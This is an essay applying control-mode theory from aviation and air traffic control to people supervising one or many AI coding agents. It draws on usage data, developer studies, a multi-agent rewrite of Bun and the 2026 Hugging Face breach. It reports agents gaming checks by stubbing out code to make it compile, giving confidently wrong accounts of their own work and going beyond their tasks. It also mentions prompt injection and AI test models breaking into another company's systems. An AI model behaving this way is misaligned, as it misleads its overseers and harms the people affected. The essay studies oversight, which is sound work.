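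Their checklist, from research on intensive care, begins with recognising and declaring the crisis. The team then stabilises the situation, and they warn that doing more of the same, faster, will not be enough. Next, the team redefines its goals, sacrificing some if necessary, and redistributes the work. Finally, it clarifies the real deadlines and adjusts its pace to them, which is close to what crews 1, 6 and 10 did with the engines. A crew that works out when it really has to land may find it has more time than it thought.

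Recognising the crisis may be the hardest step. Paries and Somvang describe a strong tendency to deny a loss of control and explain away the early signs, which delays the response when people need to act quickly. They also distinguish crises of urgency, where people have too much to do or may miss a deadline, from crises of complexity, where they do not understand what is going on. More time helps directly in a crisis of urgency, but in a crisis of complexity it helps only if people use it to find out more. Even then, they may be no better off if the situation gets worse in the meantime.

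A plan can help even if it is wrong. Paries and Somvang retell a story about soldiers lost in the Alps who found their way with a map that turned out to show the Pyrenees, and they mention airline crews who landed using the approach chart for another airfield. The plan kept these people calm and moving, and gave them something to compare with what they saw. Paries and Somvang add that an aircraft can just as easily hit a mountain when its crew has the wrong chart, so people have to keep checking the plan against the facts. These are anecdotes about people who survived, and nobody knows how many crews with the wrong chart did not. Still, they suggest why following a procedure that does not quite fit the situation can be a useful first step out of scrambled control.

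Air traffic controllers cannot stop the traffic to gain time. *Strategies in coping with complexity* (Kontogiannis and Malakis, 2013) reports from earlier studies that they cope with complex traffic by adapting their priorities. For example, a controller with too many aircraft might stop offering shortcuts and put arriving flights into holding patterns. She gives up some service so that she has fewer goals to meet at once while keeping the aircraft apart.

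Researchers have also modelled losses of control in air traffic control as failures to adapt a strategy. A controller may lose track of her own actions, hand over an aircraft badly, coordinate poorly with a colleague, or fail to choose a new approach once the old one no longer works. The researchers built this model from published research, field studies and observation, to help discuss incidents with the controllers involved and find weaknesses in the system. It describes how people lose and recover control but does not measure how often any strategy succeeds. Malakis, Kontogiannis and Kirwan (2010) pointed out in *Managing emergencies and abnormal situations in air traffic control (part I)* that research on controllers had mostly studied errors and paid little attention to the strategies controllers use in abnormal situations.

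### Displays for more than one mode

Designers can also support people in whatever mode they are in. In *Design of Multi-mode Support Systems for Airline Operations*, Feigh and Pritchett observe that airline managers work very differently on quiet and busy days, and argue that most decision aids suit only the quiet ones. An aid that calculates the best schedule needs time and neatly formatted information, and a manager with 40 or 50 departures an hour and a storm approaching often has neither.

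They propose a system with three modes of its own:

| Manager's mode | What the system would do |
|---|---|
| Strategic | Calculate the best solutions for different aims, such as the shortest delays, and compare many options with adjustable weights |
| Tactical | Support the procedure, warn when it no longer applies, and check the finished solution |
| Opportunistic | Highlight the flight in most trouble, offer one-click delays and cancellations, and warn if a solution misses a minimum standard |

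There is no display for scrambled control because Feigh and Pritchett regard opportunistic control as the lowest level that such a system can support. They also suggest that managers in tactical control may prefer a solution that is slightly worse but easier to understand. A manager with limited time can consider only a few of the many factors a computer may weigh, and she may reject an answer if she cannot follow the reasons for it.

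The opportunistic display could help managers move to a higher control mode, even though it is designed to help them act on what stands out. One-click cancellation shortens the time needed to carry out a decision, and an automatic check shortens the time needed to evaluate it. A manager who saves a few minutes on each of the first flights may have enough time to plan the rest. This use is plausible, but in the proposal the display is meant only to suit the manager's mode, not to raise it.

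The system was still only a design, and its designers planned to build a prototype and try it with airline managers. They intended to let the managers choose the display, as the earlier experiment with students had suggested. *Modeling Work for Cognitive Work Support System Design in Operational Control Centers* describes further fieldwork in airline operations centres, which found that the control modes helped to organise the different patterns of work that researchers saw there. This supports using the modes to classify what managers do, but it does not yet support the displays.

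Feigh then had experts evaluate a prototype, and reported the results in *Incorporating multiple patterns of activity into the design of cognitive work support systems* (2011). The experts' patterns of activity differed clearly between modes. Each design supported the mode it was meant for, but designs disrupted people's thinking in other modes. A manager who thinks she has ten minutes when she has three may therefore choose the strategic display and lose time on a comparison she cannot finish.

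## Supervising one AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take a series of actions toward a goal someone has given it. For example, it might edit files and run tests until a program works. Its supervisor can often gain time by changing a setting, because many agents can either wait for approval before each action or run without asking. An airline crew with damaged engines can also gain time by flying a longer path, but only while the engines keep working.

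No published study seems to have sorted supervisors of AI agents into Hollnagel's four modes. Woltjer and colleagues cite two recent applications of the model, a 2025 study of teamwork by Kannally and colleagues and the experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which 37 people played an air traffic control game. In *Strategy Selection in Teams* (2022), Paladugu, Nijveldt and colleagues put pairs of people under different levels of time pressure in a simulated search task. The study closest to AI is *Measuring Temporal Awareness for Human-Aware AI*, in which Gray, Yong and colleagues propose classifying people into the four modes to inform an AI system about the person it works with. Their 21 participants divided their time between changing demands and did not supervise an agent. The modes suggested below for supervisors are therefore inferred from the model and from data collected for other purposes.

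### An agent that waits and an agent that does not

The two arrangements differ in the time available, the A in the timing condition E + S + P < A. If an agent waits for approval, it does nothing until the supervisor answers, so A has no fixed limit. She can read the request twice or ask a colleague. She has enough time for any control mode, including strategic control.

Hollnagel's model depends on how much time people feel they have, though, and a supervisor may feel hurried when nothing is forcing her to hurry. She may have a meeting in ten minutes, or see an idle agent as wasted time. Waiting also pauses only the agent, so if it is repairing a website that is down, customers keep leaving while its request goes unanswered.

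When an agent doesn't wait for its supervisor, the supervisor has a deadline for stepping in. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) lists having enough time to act before harm occurs as one condition for effective supervision, and notes that greater autonomy can shorten that time. The deadline comes when a mistake becomes hard to undo, which may be long before the agent finishes.

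Suppose a developer asks an agent to change how an online shop calculates delivery charges, then answers her email while it runs. She looks at its log every ten minutes. An entry in the log shows that the agent is about to delete part of the live customer database, which it does 90 seconds later. The chance that she looks during those 90 seconds is 90/600, or 15%. If she needs 60 seconds to understand the entry and stop the agent, she has to look during the first 30 seconds, and the chance of that is 5%.

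She does better if she stops the agent first and works out the problem afterwards. If she can notice an odd entry and press the stop key within ten seconds, her chance of stopping it in time is 80/600, or about 13%. The stopped agent waits, so she can evaluate the log for as long as she likes, whereas a pilot can't pause an aircraft in flight. Still, 13% is poor protection, and it depends on her looking at all. A rule set beforehand that the agent must ask before it touches the live database works even while she is reading email.

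Stopping an agent can also mean losing work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who used coding agents. One said that an agent given new directions mid-task did not get back on track, so the developer had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. Someone who expects to lose half an hour of work this way may let a doubtful run continue.

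A supervisor has a fairly long time to correct most of an agent's actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed nearly a million individual actions by agents that customers had built on the company's models, and estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A developer who keeps earlier versions of her files can undo a bad edit an hour later, but she has to notice it first, and by then the agent may have done a lot of work that depends on it.

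Most runs were also short when Anthropic measured them in Claude Code, its coding agent. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The agent therefore usually stops before the supervisor can do much more than skim its log, and it waits while she evaluates the work. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, then fell somewhat. Real deadlines thus affected a small share of turns, though probably a larger share of the work. Agents have improved a great deal since, and the share may well be higher now.

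### Approving actions one at a time

How much time the developer feels she has depends on how many requests she gets. If the agent asks 60 times and she has ten minutes to spare, she has ten seconds per request, which is enough to read a command but not to open the file it changes. She could instead let the agent read files and run tests without asking, a rule she has to think through only once. If that leaves ten requests, the same ten minutes give her a minute for each.

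A supervisor can easily predict the agent's next action, because each approval request shows exactly what it will be, but has much less information about where the series of actions is heading. Sixty reasonable approvals can add up to a badly designed program, much as the pump operator's responses to each alarm made sense separately but did not form a plan.

The requests also narrow the goals she attends to. Each one prompts her to consider whether this command is safe, though she has several other goals in the situation. In a survey reported in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, Reyna and colleagues, 2025), 67 of 99 experienced developers said they cared about software qualities such as correctness and readability when working with agents. She can see hardly any of these qualities in a single command.

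Repetition may matter more than any of this. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, argues that people who must click "OK" every few steps tire of it and stop making safe decisions. In the 2005 table, choosing by habit is a sign of opportunistic control, which the table pairs with barely enough time. But a supervisor approving actions may have plenty of time, an easily predicted action and one goal, and still click by habit. Monotony is not one of Hollnagel's three main factors, so the model on its own would place her in too high a control mode.

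An approval rate alone does not show whether people approve requests by habit. *The human in the loop illusion*, a Resilient Cyber newsletter article, gives a second-hand figure of 93% in its discussion of permission requests in Claude Code. Even an exact figure would be ambiguous. Suppose that five out of 100 requests are harmful. A careful supervisor who rejects those five and two harmless ones approves 93. A supervisor who rejects seven at random also approves 93, including, on average, between four and five of the harmful ones. Researchers would need to know which requests each supervisor rejected to tell them apart.

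Users can avoid the fatigue by having software handle the approvals. Willison prefers Claude Code's "auto mode", which does this, to constant requests, though he points out that it would not have prevented the action in 11% of the cases he was discussing. The agent then mostly works without waiting for the supervisor, who still decides which actions the software may approve.

People are involved in fewer of an agent's actions when tasks are harder. Anthropic estimated that a human was involved in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many, and that experienced users, who give agents more freedom, may also bring harder tasks. An AI model made these estimates and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so both figures are upper bounds.

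### Letting one agent run

Thomas Sheridan's older account of supervising machines divides the work into planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. The machines he had in mind mostly carried out goals or instructions that people had specified, whereas a coding agent decides more about how to do the task. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) therefore adapts his account to coding agents, with seven stages and loops between them. The developer who wants new delivery charges knows what result she wants but not how the agent will produce it, so she cannot easily tell whether an unexpected step is a mistake or a sensible choice.

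An agent can also become less predictable during a run. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that an agent would make an important technical decision, forget it hours later and decide differently in another part of the project. Another had seen an agent, after 30 minutes to an hour, start doing things nobody had requested. Willison worries most about prompt injection, in which an outsider hides malicious instructions in material that the agent reads. An agent that behaved well in 50 earlier runs may then do something its supervisor has no reason to expect.

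An agent's account of its own work can be wrong. One developer estimated that about 10% of the agent's explanations were wrong, and said it gave them as confidently as the right ones. The developers still tended to assume that an agent had followed its plan, and to judge the result by how good the plan looked.

In a long run, the supervisor has to state her goals at the start. If she forgets one while approving single actions, she can bring it up at the next request, but in a long run the agent works without it until the review. An experienced colleague would know without being told that the delivery charges must stay easy to change next year. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that agents handle such unstated requirements badly, and that developers often cannot tell beforehand how much they need to spell out.

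In Anthropic's data, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Each question makes the agent wait at a point where the outcome may be hard to predict, which gives the supervisor time for a full cycle. The most common reason for stopping, in 35% of cases, was to offer a choice between approaches. A supervisor who simply takes the most attractive of the options offered is still choosing from what is in front of her, and the right approach may not be one of them. The questions also don't help with mistakes the agent makes without stopping, and Anthropic cautions that it may stop at the wrong moments.

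### Reliability as a measure of predictability

The contextual control model has no unit for predictability. An agent's success rate is a rough substitute. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, expresses this as a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Anthropic quotes METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025 that newer ones have since passed.

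An agent's success is hardest to predict at its 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A supervisor who knows only that success rate can predict the outcome no better than a coin toss. On tasks where the agent succeeds 80% of the time, she can expect success and be right four times in five. The 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon, and it is more useful for deciding what to delegate.

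Better models do not automatically make her work more predictable. A new model will surprise her less often on the old tasks, but if she gives it tasks twice as long, it may again fail about half the time. Anthropic suspects that users attempt more ambitious tasks over time. METR's tests leave out interaction with people and real consequences. The five hours measure how difficult a task is, not how long the agent runs.

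A success rate does not show where the agent will fail either, so the supervisor still has to check. The value of dividing a job into pieces depends on those checks. In an invented example, an agent completes a five-hour job 50% of the time and a one-hour job 80% of the time. The supervisor splits the long job into five pieces, and failures are independent of one another:

| What the supervisor does | Chance that the whole job is right |
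|---|---|
| Gives the agent the job in one piece | 50% |
| Splits it and checks nothing | 33% |
| Splits it, spots half of the failures and has the agent redo those pieces once | 53% |
| Splits it, spots every failure and has the agent redo those pieces once | 82% |

With perfect checks, each piece comes out right in 96% of cases (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8), and all five come out right in about 82% (0.96⁵). With checks that miss half of the failures, she gains only three percentage points for a lot of work. Splitting a job makes the agent's work easier to predict only if she can recognise a bad piece.

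Huang and colleagues surveyed experienced developers and counted how many called agents suitable or unsuitable for various kinds of work. For small, simple tasks, 33 called them suitable and 1 unsuitable, and for repetitive tasks the count was 26 to 0. It was 3 to 16 for complex tasks, 2 to 15 for work that needs knowledge of the business, and 5 to 23 for producing code that needs no checking or changes. These judgements date from autumn 2025 and agents have since improved, so the boundaries between suitable and unsuitable work have probably moved. Knowing roughly where they are still helps a developer decide in advance which tasks to watch closely, whereas a success rate averaged over all tasks does not.

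How often people have to intervene is another possible measure. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. An AI model judged difficulty and success. Fewer interventions could also mean that people had stopped monitoring the agent, although the rising success rate makes this less likely.

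### How supervision changes with experience

Claude Code asks for approval of each action unless the user changes the setting. In Anthropic's data, users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

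Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving each action and instead step in when something goes wrong, which it takes as a sign of active monitoring. In terms of the contextual control model, they would be replacing many small, habitual decisions with a few larger ones, perhaps with a better idea of when to intervene.

Closer monitoring is not the only possible explanation for the higher interruption rate among experienced users. New users can refuse an action at the approval prompt instead of interrupting, so some of the extra interruptions may replace refusals. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. If their turns were nearly twice as long and the chance of an interruption in any given minute stayed the same, the rate would rise from 5% to 9% without anyone monitoring more closely. The roughly nine in ten turns without an interruption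 also include both turns that users watched carefully and turns they didn't watch.

As participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment gained experience over three sessions of the air traffic game, they felt they had more mental resources to spare and chose more planned modes of control. That makes Anthropic's reading more plausible. However, people learn much better from a game that penalizes mistakes immediately than from an agent whose mistakes may surface weeks later.

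Anthropic also lists users' reasons for interrupting, which an AI model inferred from records of 500,000 interruptions. In 32% of cases, users supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users had received enough help to continue alone (7%) or wanted to take the next step themselves (7%), and 5% changed what they wanted. These reasons mostly don't show whether the user noticed a problem by chance or during a planned check.

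### Plans and rules, or whatever stands out

The behaviour of people supervising one AI agent can be read as opportunistic, meaning they answer prompts as they appear and react to whatever catches their eye, or as tactical, meaning they work from plans, tests and rules for review. Both readings have support, mostly from two studies of software developers in the second half of 2025.

Huang and colleagues watched 13 experienced developers work with agents for 45 minutes each, and much of what they saw looks tactical. Eleven developers controlled the design by writing a plan themselves or revising the agent's. Two had plans of about 70 steps but never let the agent carry out more than six at once. The median across the group was 1.8 steps per prompt. The nine who used agents to code in their own area of expertise reviewed every change. Three who worked on unfamiliar tasks did not necessarily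 read the code but watched the agent's decisions and tested the program.

The interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that developers' control mode varied with the stage of the work. Before a run, some developers listed things the agent must never delete, maintained a file of standing instructions, or agreed a plan with the agent and divided it into small tasks. During the run, they rarely watched. Most never looked at the agent's reasoning on their own initiative, and those who did skimmed it. They noticed trouble through signs such as an unusually long running time, and relying on such signs is close to the textbook description of opportunistic control. Afterwards, they compared the old and new code, ran tests and corrected mistakes.

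| Stage | What developers typically did | Nearest mode |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run | Set limits, agreed a plan, divided the task | Tactical |
| During the run | Glanced at the log, reacted to conspicuous signs | Opportunistic |
| After the run | Read changes and ran tests, sometimes with shortcuts | Tactical, or between tactical and opportunistic |

The two readings largely describe different moments in the same person's work. Similarly, one airline crew planned its landing well while handling its engines opportunistically. Glancing at the log isn't necessarily a weakness, either. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that developers skipped the monitoring because they had already made the tasks small enough to check at the end. Someone who decides beforehand not to watch a five-minute run, because she will read every changed line afterwards, is following a plan. The same habit is much riskier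 for runs of several hours, and the interviews suggest that quick scans let subtle errors through.

The two readings do conflict over the shortcuts. Some developers treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. "Accept it if the tests pass" is a rule, and rules belong to tactical control. But a person who checks only whether the test result is green is judging the outcome by its most visible feature, which the 2005 table places in a lower mode. This person chooses in one mode and evaluates in another, like the tired operator who followed her card without looking at the flow reading. The shortcut is worse if the agent wrote the tests, because one misunderstanding can then affect both the code and the tests.

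Developers adjusted their scrutiny to the stakes, which they knew before the run, rather than to whatever stood out. This favours the tactical reading. One developer read and approved every line in serious projects because colleagues would rely on him to know how the code worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on a prototype he needed just for a demonstration. The prototype also served a single goal, so it may have needed only a quick look.

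This evidence comes from people likely to supervise well. Huang and colleagues recruited their survey respondents from users of AI projects on the programming site GitHub. Of 4,141 people, 249 answered, and they analysed 99 of those responses. They acknowledge that recruiting this way favoured people with a positive view of AI. The 13 developers they observed knew that researchers were watching and described their thinking aloud, which may have made them more careful. At least four of these developers followed the agent's reasoning as it worked, whereas most of the 17 people Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed said they never did so unprompted. Twelve of those 17 worked at the same company as the researchers. Software is also unusually easy to check, because a developer can run it. Anthropic expects supervision to develop more slowly, or differently, in fields where checking a result takes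 as much expertise as producing it.

Researchers could separate the readings by planting faults. In the delivery-charge job, one fault could make a test fail, while another could pass every test but charge customers on islands the mainland rate. A supervisor who reacts to whatever stands out will catch the first fault and miss the second, while one whose review rules include trying an address in each delivery zone will catch both. The researchers would have to record each supervisor's rules before the run, because a planner whose list omits the islands will also miss the second fault. They could then give half of the participants an agent that waits and the other half one that doesn't, and measure how the real deadline affects the choice.

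## Supervising many AI agents, and responding to incidents

A developer whose agent works alone for half an hour has little to do while it runs, so she may start a second agent, then a third. If she keeps adding agents, eventually she can't give each one the attention it needs. Researchers who studied teams of robots in the early 2000s worked out how to calculate roughly where that limit lies, and their calculation applies to AI agents with a few corrections.

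### How many agents one person can serve

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define "fan-out" as the number of robots one person can effectively operate at once. It depends on two durations. Neglect time is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person must then spend on it before she can leave it alone again.

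Fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

If an agent runs for 25 minutes alone and then needs 5 minutes of attention, the fan-out is 30/5, or 6. While the first agent runs, the developer can spend 5 minutes on each of five others before returning to it.

With ten agents, she can give each one only three of the five minutes it needs every half hour. If she gives each the full five, a round takes 50 minutes. If the agents wait for her, each is idle for 20 of those 50 minutes, and she still completes 12 reviews an hour, as she did with six agents, so the other four add nothing. If they don't wait, each works unattended for 45 minutes, although its work is acceptable for only 25.

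The five minutes cover evaluating, choosing and acting in the timing condition. Suppose evaluating takes three minutes, and choosing and acting take one each. A developer with only three minutes per agent then has to cut evaluating to one minute to fit in the other two steps. The pump operator was in a similar position after her first action failed, but the developer's time ran short because of starting four more agents.

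Supervising ten agents also gives her ten goals. She can attend fully to six and ignore four, or attend to all ten superficially. Neither is necessarily wrong, but if she doesn't choose, she will probably attend to whichever agents finish first.

The fan-out also depends on the standard she sets. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) shows that a person who demands better performance must return to each robot sooner, and so can manage fewer. The developer can also raise the number by checking less. If she settles for a three-minute check, the formula gives 28/3, or about nine agents. Someone who says she supervises nine agents may have excellent agents or may be checking them carelessly.

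### What each extra agent costs

The formula treats interaction time as fixed, but Olsen and Goodrich expected it to rise with the number of robots. They divided it into four parts: choosing which robot to deal with, understanding its situation, planning what it should do and giving the instruction. A person with one robot and nothing else to do can skip the first part and most of the second. Olsen and Goodrich thought the effort of regaining context was probably the main limit on fan-out, however capable the robots were.

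Suppose that each additional agent adds half a minute to every interaction, because the developer has more to remember and choose from. With four agents, each interaction takes 6.5 minutes, so the developer spends 19.5 minutes on the other three, which is within the 25 minutes that an agent can run alone. With five agents, each interaction takes seven minutes and the other four take 28, which is too long. The extra half minute per agent therefore lowers the fan-out from six to four.

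Olsen and Goodrich compare three ways of choosing the next robot, using a guard who watches security cameras as an example:

| Way of choosing | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The system shows each camera in turn | Choosing takes no effort | A fast intrusion may happen on a camera that is not showing |
| The guard sees a summary of all cameras and picks one | The choice is probably better | Choosing takes longer as cameras are added |
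| The system shows the camera with the most movement | Choosing takes almost no effort | In a storm, the guard watches trees waving in the car park |

The third way is efficient, but the guard then works on whatever the system makes prominent, which is close to opportunistic control. Olsen and Goodrich also mention a robot that the operator should abandon because its wheel is broken. If the system ranks robots by lack of progress, this one stays at the top of the list. An AI agent that keeps failing the same test could take up a developer's afternoon in the same way.

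Crandall and colleagues extend the calculation to teams whose members differ. A person can manage the team if she can deal with all the other robots in the time any one robot can be left alone. Suppose two agents can each run for 25 minutes and a third for only eight, and each needs five minutes of attention. The first two take ten minutes together, which is longer than the third can be left, so the team fails the test even though the developer would be busy only about 72% of the time. She can still manage if she visits the third agent between the other two, but she has to plan that order beforehand. If she goes round the agents in turn, the third will be left too long in every round.

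Researchers can also measure fan-out directly by giving someone more robots than she can use and counting how many are working acceptably at a given moment. With ten agents that wait, the developer in the first example has five at work on average, no more than with six.

Crandall and colleagues assume that one robot's performance does not affect another's, which often does not hold for agents that edit the same program. In *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025), Perkins, Johnson and colleagues present a model that they say is more accurate than those that rely on neglect time.

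### Reviewers with twice the load

The best evidence on how people cope when agents produce more than they can check comes from a single software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer announced a goal for each engineer to complete twice as many pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program that a colleague usually reviews before it takes effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied what happened after the announcement, using company records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 rather than developers' accounts of their work.

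The company reached the goal in the tenth month. By then it labelled about 90% of the requests as written by AI. The total number of requests was 3.1 times its level in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The share of requests that received each kind of review changed as follows:

| Kind of review | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
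| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a comment written by a person | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approval by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated review by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

People did at least as much careful reviewing in total as before. If the volume tripled while the share with written comments fell from 39% to 21%, the number of reviews with comments rose by roughly two thirds, about as much as the number of reviewers did. The median reviewer commented on about three requests a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. Her capacity for full evaluation seems to have been fixed, and she approved most of the extra requests quickly.

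Reviewers also did not approve requests more readily because AI had written them. He and colleagues compared AI-written requests with other requests by the same author in the same month, allowing for size. AI-written requests were just as likely to get a human review, received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer from the first human review to completion. So the shortage of attention affected all requests, AI-written or not.

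The company kept up mainly by sending less work through careful review. Before the increase, the slowest tenth of requests with a commented review took at least 63 hours. That threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, even though a much smaller share of requests received such reviews.

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. He and colleagues warn that this measure misses faults that surface late and code that becomes hard to maintain, but the lack of a rise is still evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Some of the requests that nobody commented on probably needed no comment, so approving them quickly would have been a sensible use of scarce attention.

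The mode therefore depends on why a reviewer approved a request without comment. Late in the period, the company began to let automated checks approve some requests, and He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes can skip human review. A reviewer who follows such a rule is in tactical control, while one who approves whatever is left at the end of the day is in opportunistic or even scrambled control. The company's records look the same in both cases. They also do not show how many agents each developer ran, and the reviewers were checking their colleagues' work rather than supervising the agents directly.

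*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open-source projects from 224 organisations that publish code for AI research. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI, but under 30% of those from "fleet operators", people who seem to run many agents. Fleet operators' rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, so much of the gap existed before they had fleets. The measure also leaves out authors' checks of their own work, so code counts as unreviewed even if a developer reads every line her agents write.

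*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests that people wrote with AI were closed without an explicit review. Reviewers approved these requests faster, and with less scrutiny, when they came from contributors who owned little of the code than when they came from core members. Reviewers who adjusted their attention to the risk would probably do the opposite, since newcomers know the code least.

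### One engineer and 64 agents

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) gives the most detailed account of one person directing many agents. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, describes moving it from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days in May 2026. He used about 50 workflows, which are loops that hand out tasks to agents and collect the results. At most four workflows ran at once, each with 16 agents, for a peak of about 64. The account is entirely self-reported, and Sumner has an interest in the outcome because Anthropic employs him, owns Bun and makes the Claude models that did the work.

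Sumner made most of the important decisions before the agents wrote any code. He considered replacing the program piece by piece but decided to do it all at once, because he had learned that a gradual change leaves a lot of temporary code behind. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how each pattern in the old language should look in the new one, and saved the result as a guide for the agents. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.

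Sumner also left most of the review to other agents, which checked the code before it was accepted. They saw only the changes and had instructions to look for faults. To repair about 16,000 errors, the agents worked in teams of four, in which one made the repair, two reviewed it and one applied the corrections. Sumner had 64 agents but only four workflows to watch, and he says he monitored the workflows for most of the 11 days.

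Sumner could not have checked everything himself. The finished change added just over a million lines. Reading it at 1,000 lines an hour, which would be very fast for careful review, would take 1,000 hours, and 11 days contain only 264. He says he read a lot of the code next to the original, and otherwise checked whether the reviewing agents were catching the differences.

Some of the trouble surprised Sumner. About two minutes into the main run, agents began undoing one another's work because they shared the same files, a case the fan-out model excludes. Later, agents he had asked to make the program compile replaced difficult parts with empty placeholders. The computer also ran out of disk space and crashed several times. When the agents went wrong, he usually changed the instructions for all of them instead of repairing the individual mistake. He relied on feedback, noticing these problems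 only after they appeared, but his corrections also prevented the next ones.

By this account, Sumner was mostly in strategic control during the preparation and in tactical or strategic control afterwards. The model would predict this, because his circumstances were unusually favourable. Unlike most people who supervise agents, he already had a working version of the program, and it defined the desired result almost completely. Its tests contained over a million checks, and they worked on the new version without changes because they were written in a third language. Nothing reached users until Sumner decided to release it, so he could usually stop and think.

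Even so, 19 known faults got past the tests and the reviewers, so a supervisor who relied on the passing tests alone would have missed them all. Most were in code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. The team fixed them later.

Outsiders can check some of the results but not how Sumner divided his attention. Willison (2026) looked inside his own copy of Claude Code for evidence that it used the new version of Bun, as Sumner claimed. He found the number of a Bun version that had not yet been officially released, which supports the claim but doesn't show whether Sumner planned as calmly as he describes.

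### Goals set in advance and results that arrive together

Sumner's project suggests that people with many agents move up to strategic control, because they can no longer follow single actions and have to think about goals and how to divide the work. But a person can start many agents in any control mode, just as they can do Michon's task of planning a trip in any mode. A developer may start ten agents just because she happened to have ten ideas.

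A second reading is that such people set goals strategically but deal with the results opportunistically. Hollnagel's model gives a good reason to expect this. The developer chooses when to start an agent, so she can think about its goal for as long as she likes, but she doesn't choose when it finishes. If ten agents finish within a quarter of an hour and each needs five minutes, she has 50 minutes of work, and the later results may get only a glance. She can therefore feel that she has plenty of time in the morning and very little after lunch, even with the same agents all day.

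He and colleagues' figures fit this second reading, since reviewers still gave full attention to about as many requests as before and approved more of the rest without comment. Sumner's project fits the first, mainly because he arranged beforehand for tests and other agents to check most of the results. Besides the number of agents, the two cases differ in how closely related the work was. Sumner's agents worked on parts of one job with a shared standard, whereas reviewers in a large company face many unrelated changes and must recover the context of each. Supervisors whose agents do unrelated jobs are therefore more likely to resemble the reviewers once they have exceeded their fan-out.

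They can avoid this by creating time, as some of the airline crews did. A developer can decline to start a seventh agent, or let a finished one wait until she has five free minutes. But people may find it hard to leave agents idle when their employer counts completed requests, as the company that He and colleagues studied did.

None of these studies recorded the order in which supervisors opened finished work, which would help to distinguish the two readings. Someone who starts with the riskiest result, or follows a rule for sampling results, is looking further ahead than someone who opens the latest notification.

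### Responders to the Hugging Face breach

Supervision of many agents can also fail badly enough to cause an emergency. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that in July 2026, AI models OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The two companies responded separately at first because neither knew the other was involved.

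The cybersecurity news site CyberScoop reports that, by OpenAI's account, the behaviour that led to the July breach emerged in the company's research environment more than two months earlier. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others.

This looks like opportunistic control, but the evidence also fits other explanations. Someone who misses a sign may be overloaded or watching the wrong display, while someone who sees it and carries on may have weighed it against other goals and judged it harmless. A fair assessment of the staff would depend on how many similar signs they had seen that turned out to mean nothing. They may also have explained away early signs, a tendency that Paries and Somvang describe.

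Hugging Face detected the breach itself. In its *Security incident disclosure* of 16 July, the earliest public account, it reported that it had detected and responded to the intrusion "earlier this week". It was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected partners' or customers' data, and described the case as different from anything it had handled before. According to the news site The Record, Hugging Face contained the attack and reported it to the police without knowing who was responsible.

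According to IT Brief Australia, which relays the company's account, detection depended on a system Hugging Face already had in place, which used AI to sort important security signals from routine activity. The combination of several signals revealed the intrusion. Investigators then used AI agents to go through a log of more than 17,000 events, reconstruct the order of events and find out which passwords and keys the intruder had touched. At ten seconds per event, one person would have needed about 47 hours just to read the log. The agents greatly shortened the evaluation part of the timing condition.

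Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that the investigators began with leading commercial models, whose safety restrictions blocked work on malicious software and incident response, and then switched to another model, GLM. The switch could reflect opportunistic control, if they took the next tool to hand, or tactical control, if they had a list of alternatives. The refusals lengthened the evaluation when time probably mattered most. A team that had already tried its tools on an old incident would have known about the restrictions.

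OpenAI discovered that it was responsible for the attack when, after an internal investigation, it asked Hugging Face to cancel certain credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. OpenAI publicly acknowledged this on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure. This account comes from *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a presentation that OpenAI gave in August.

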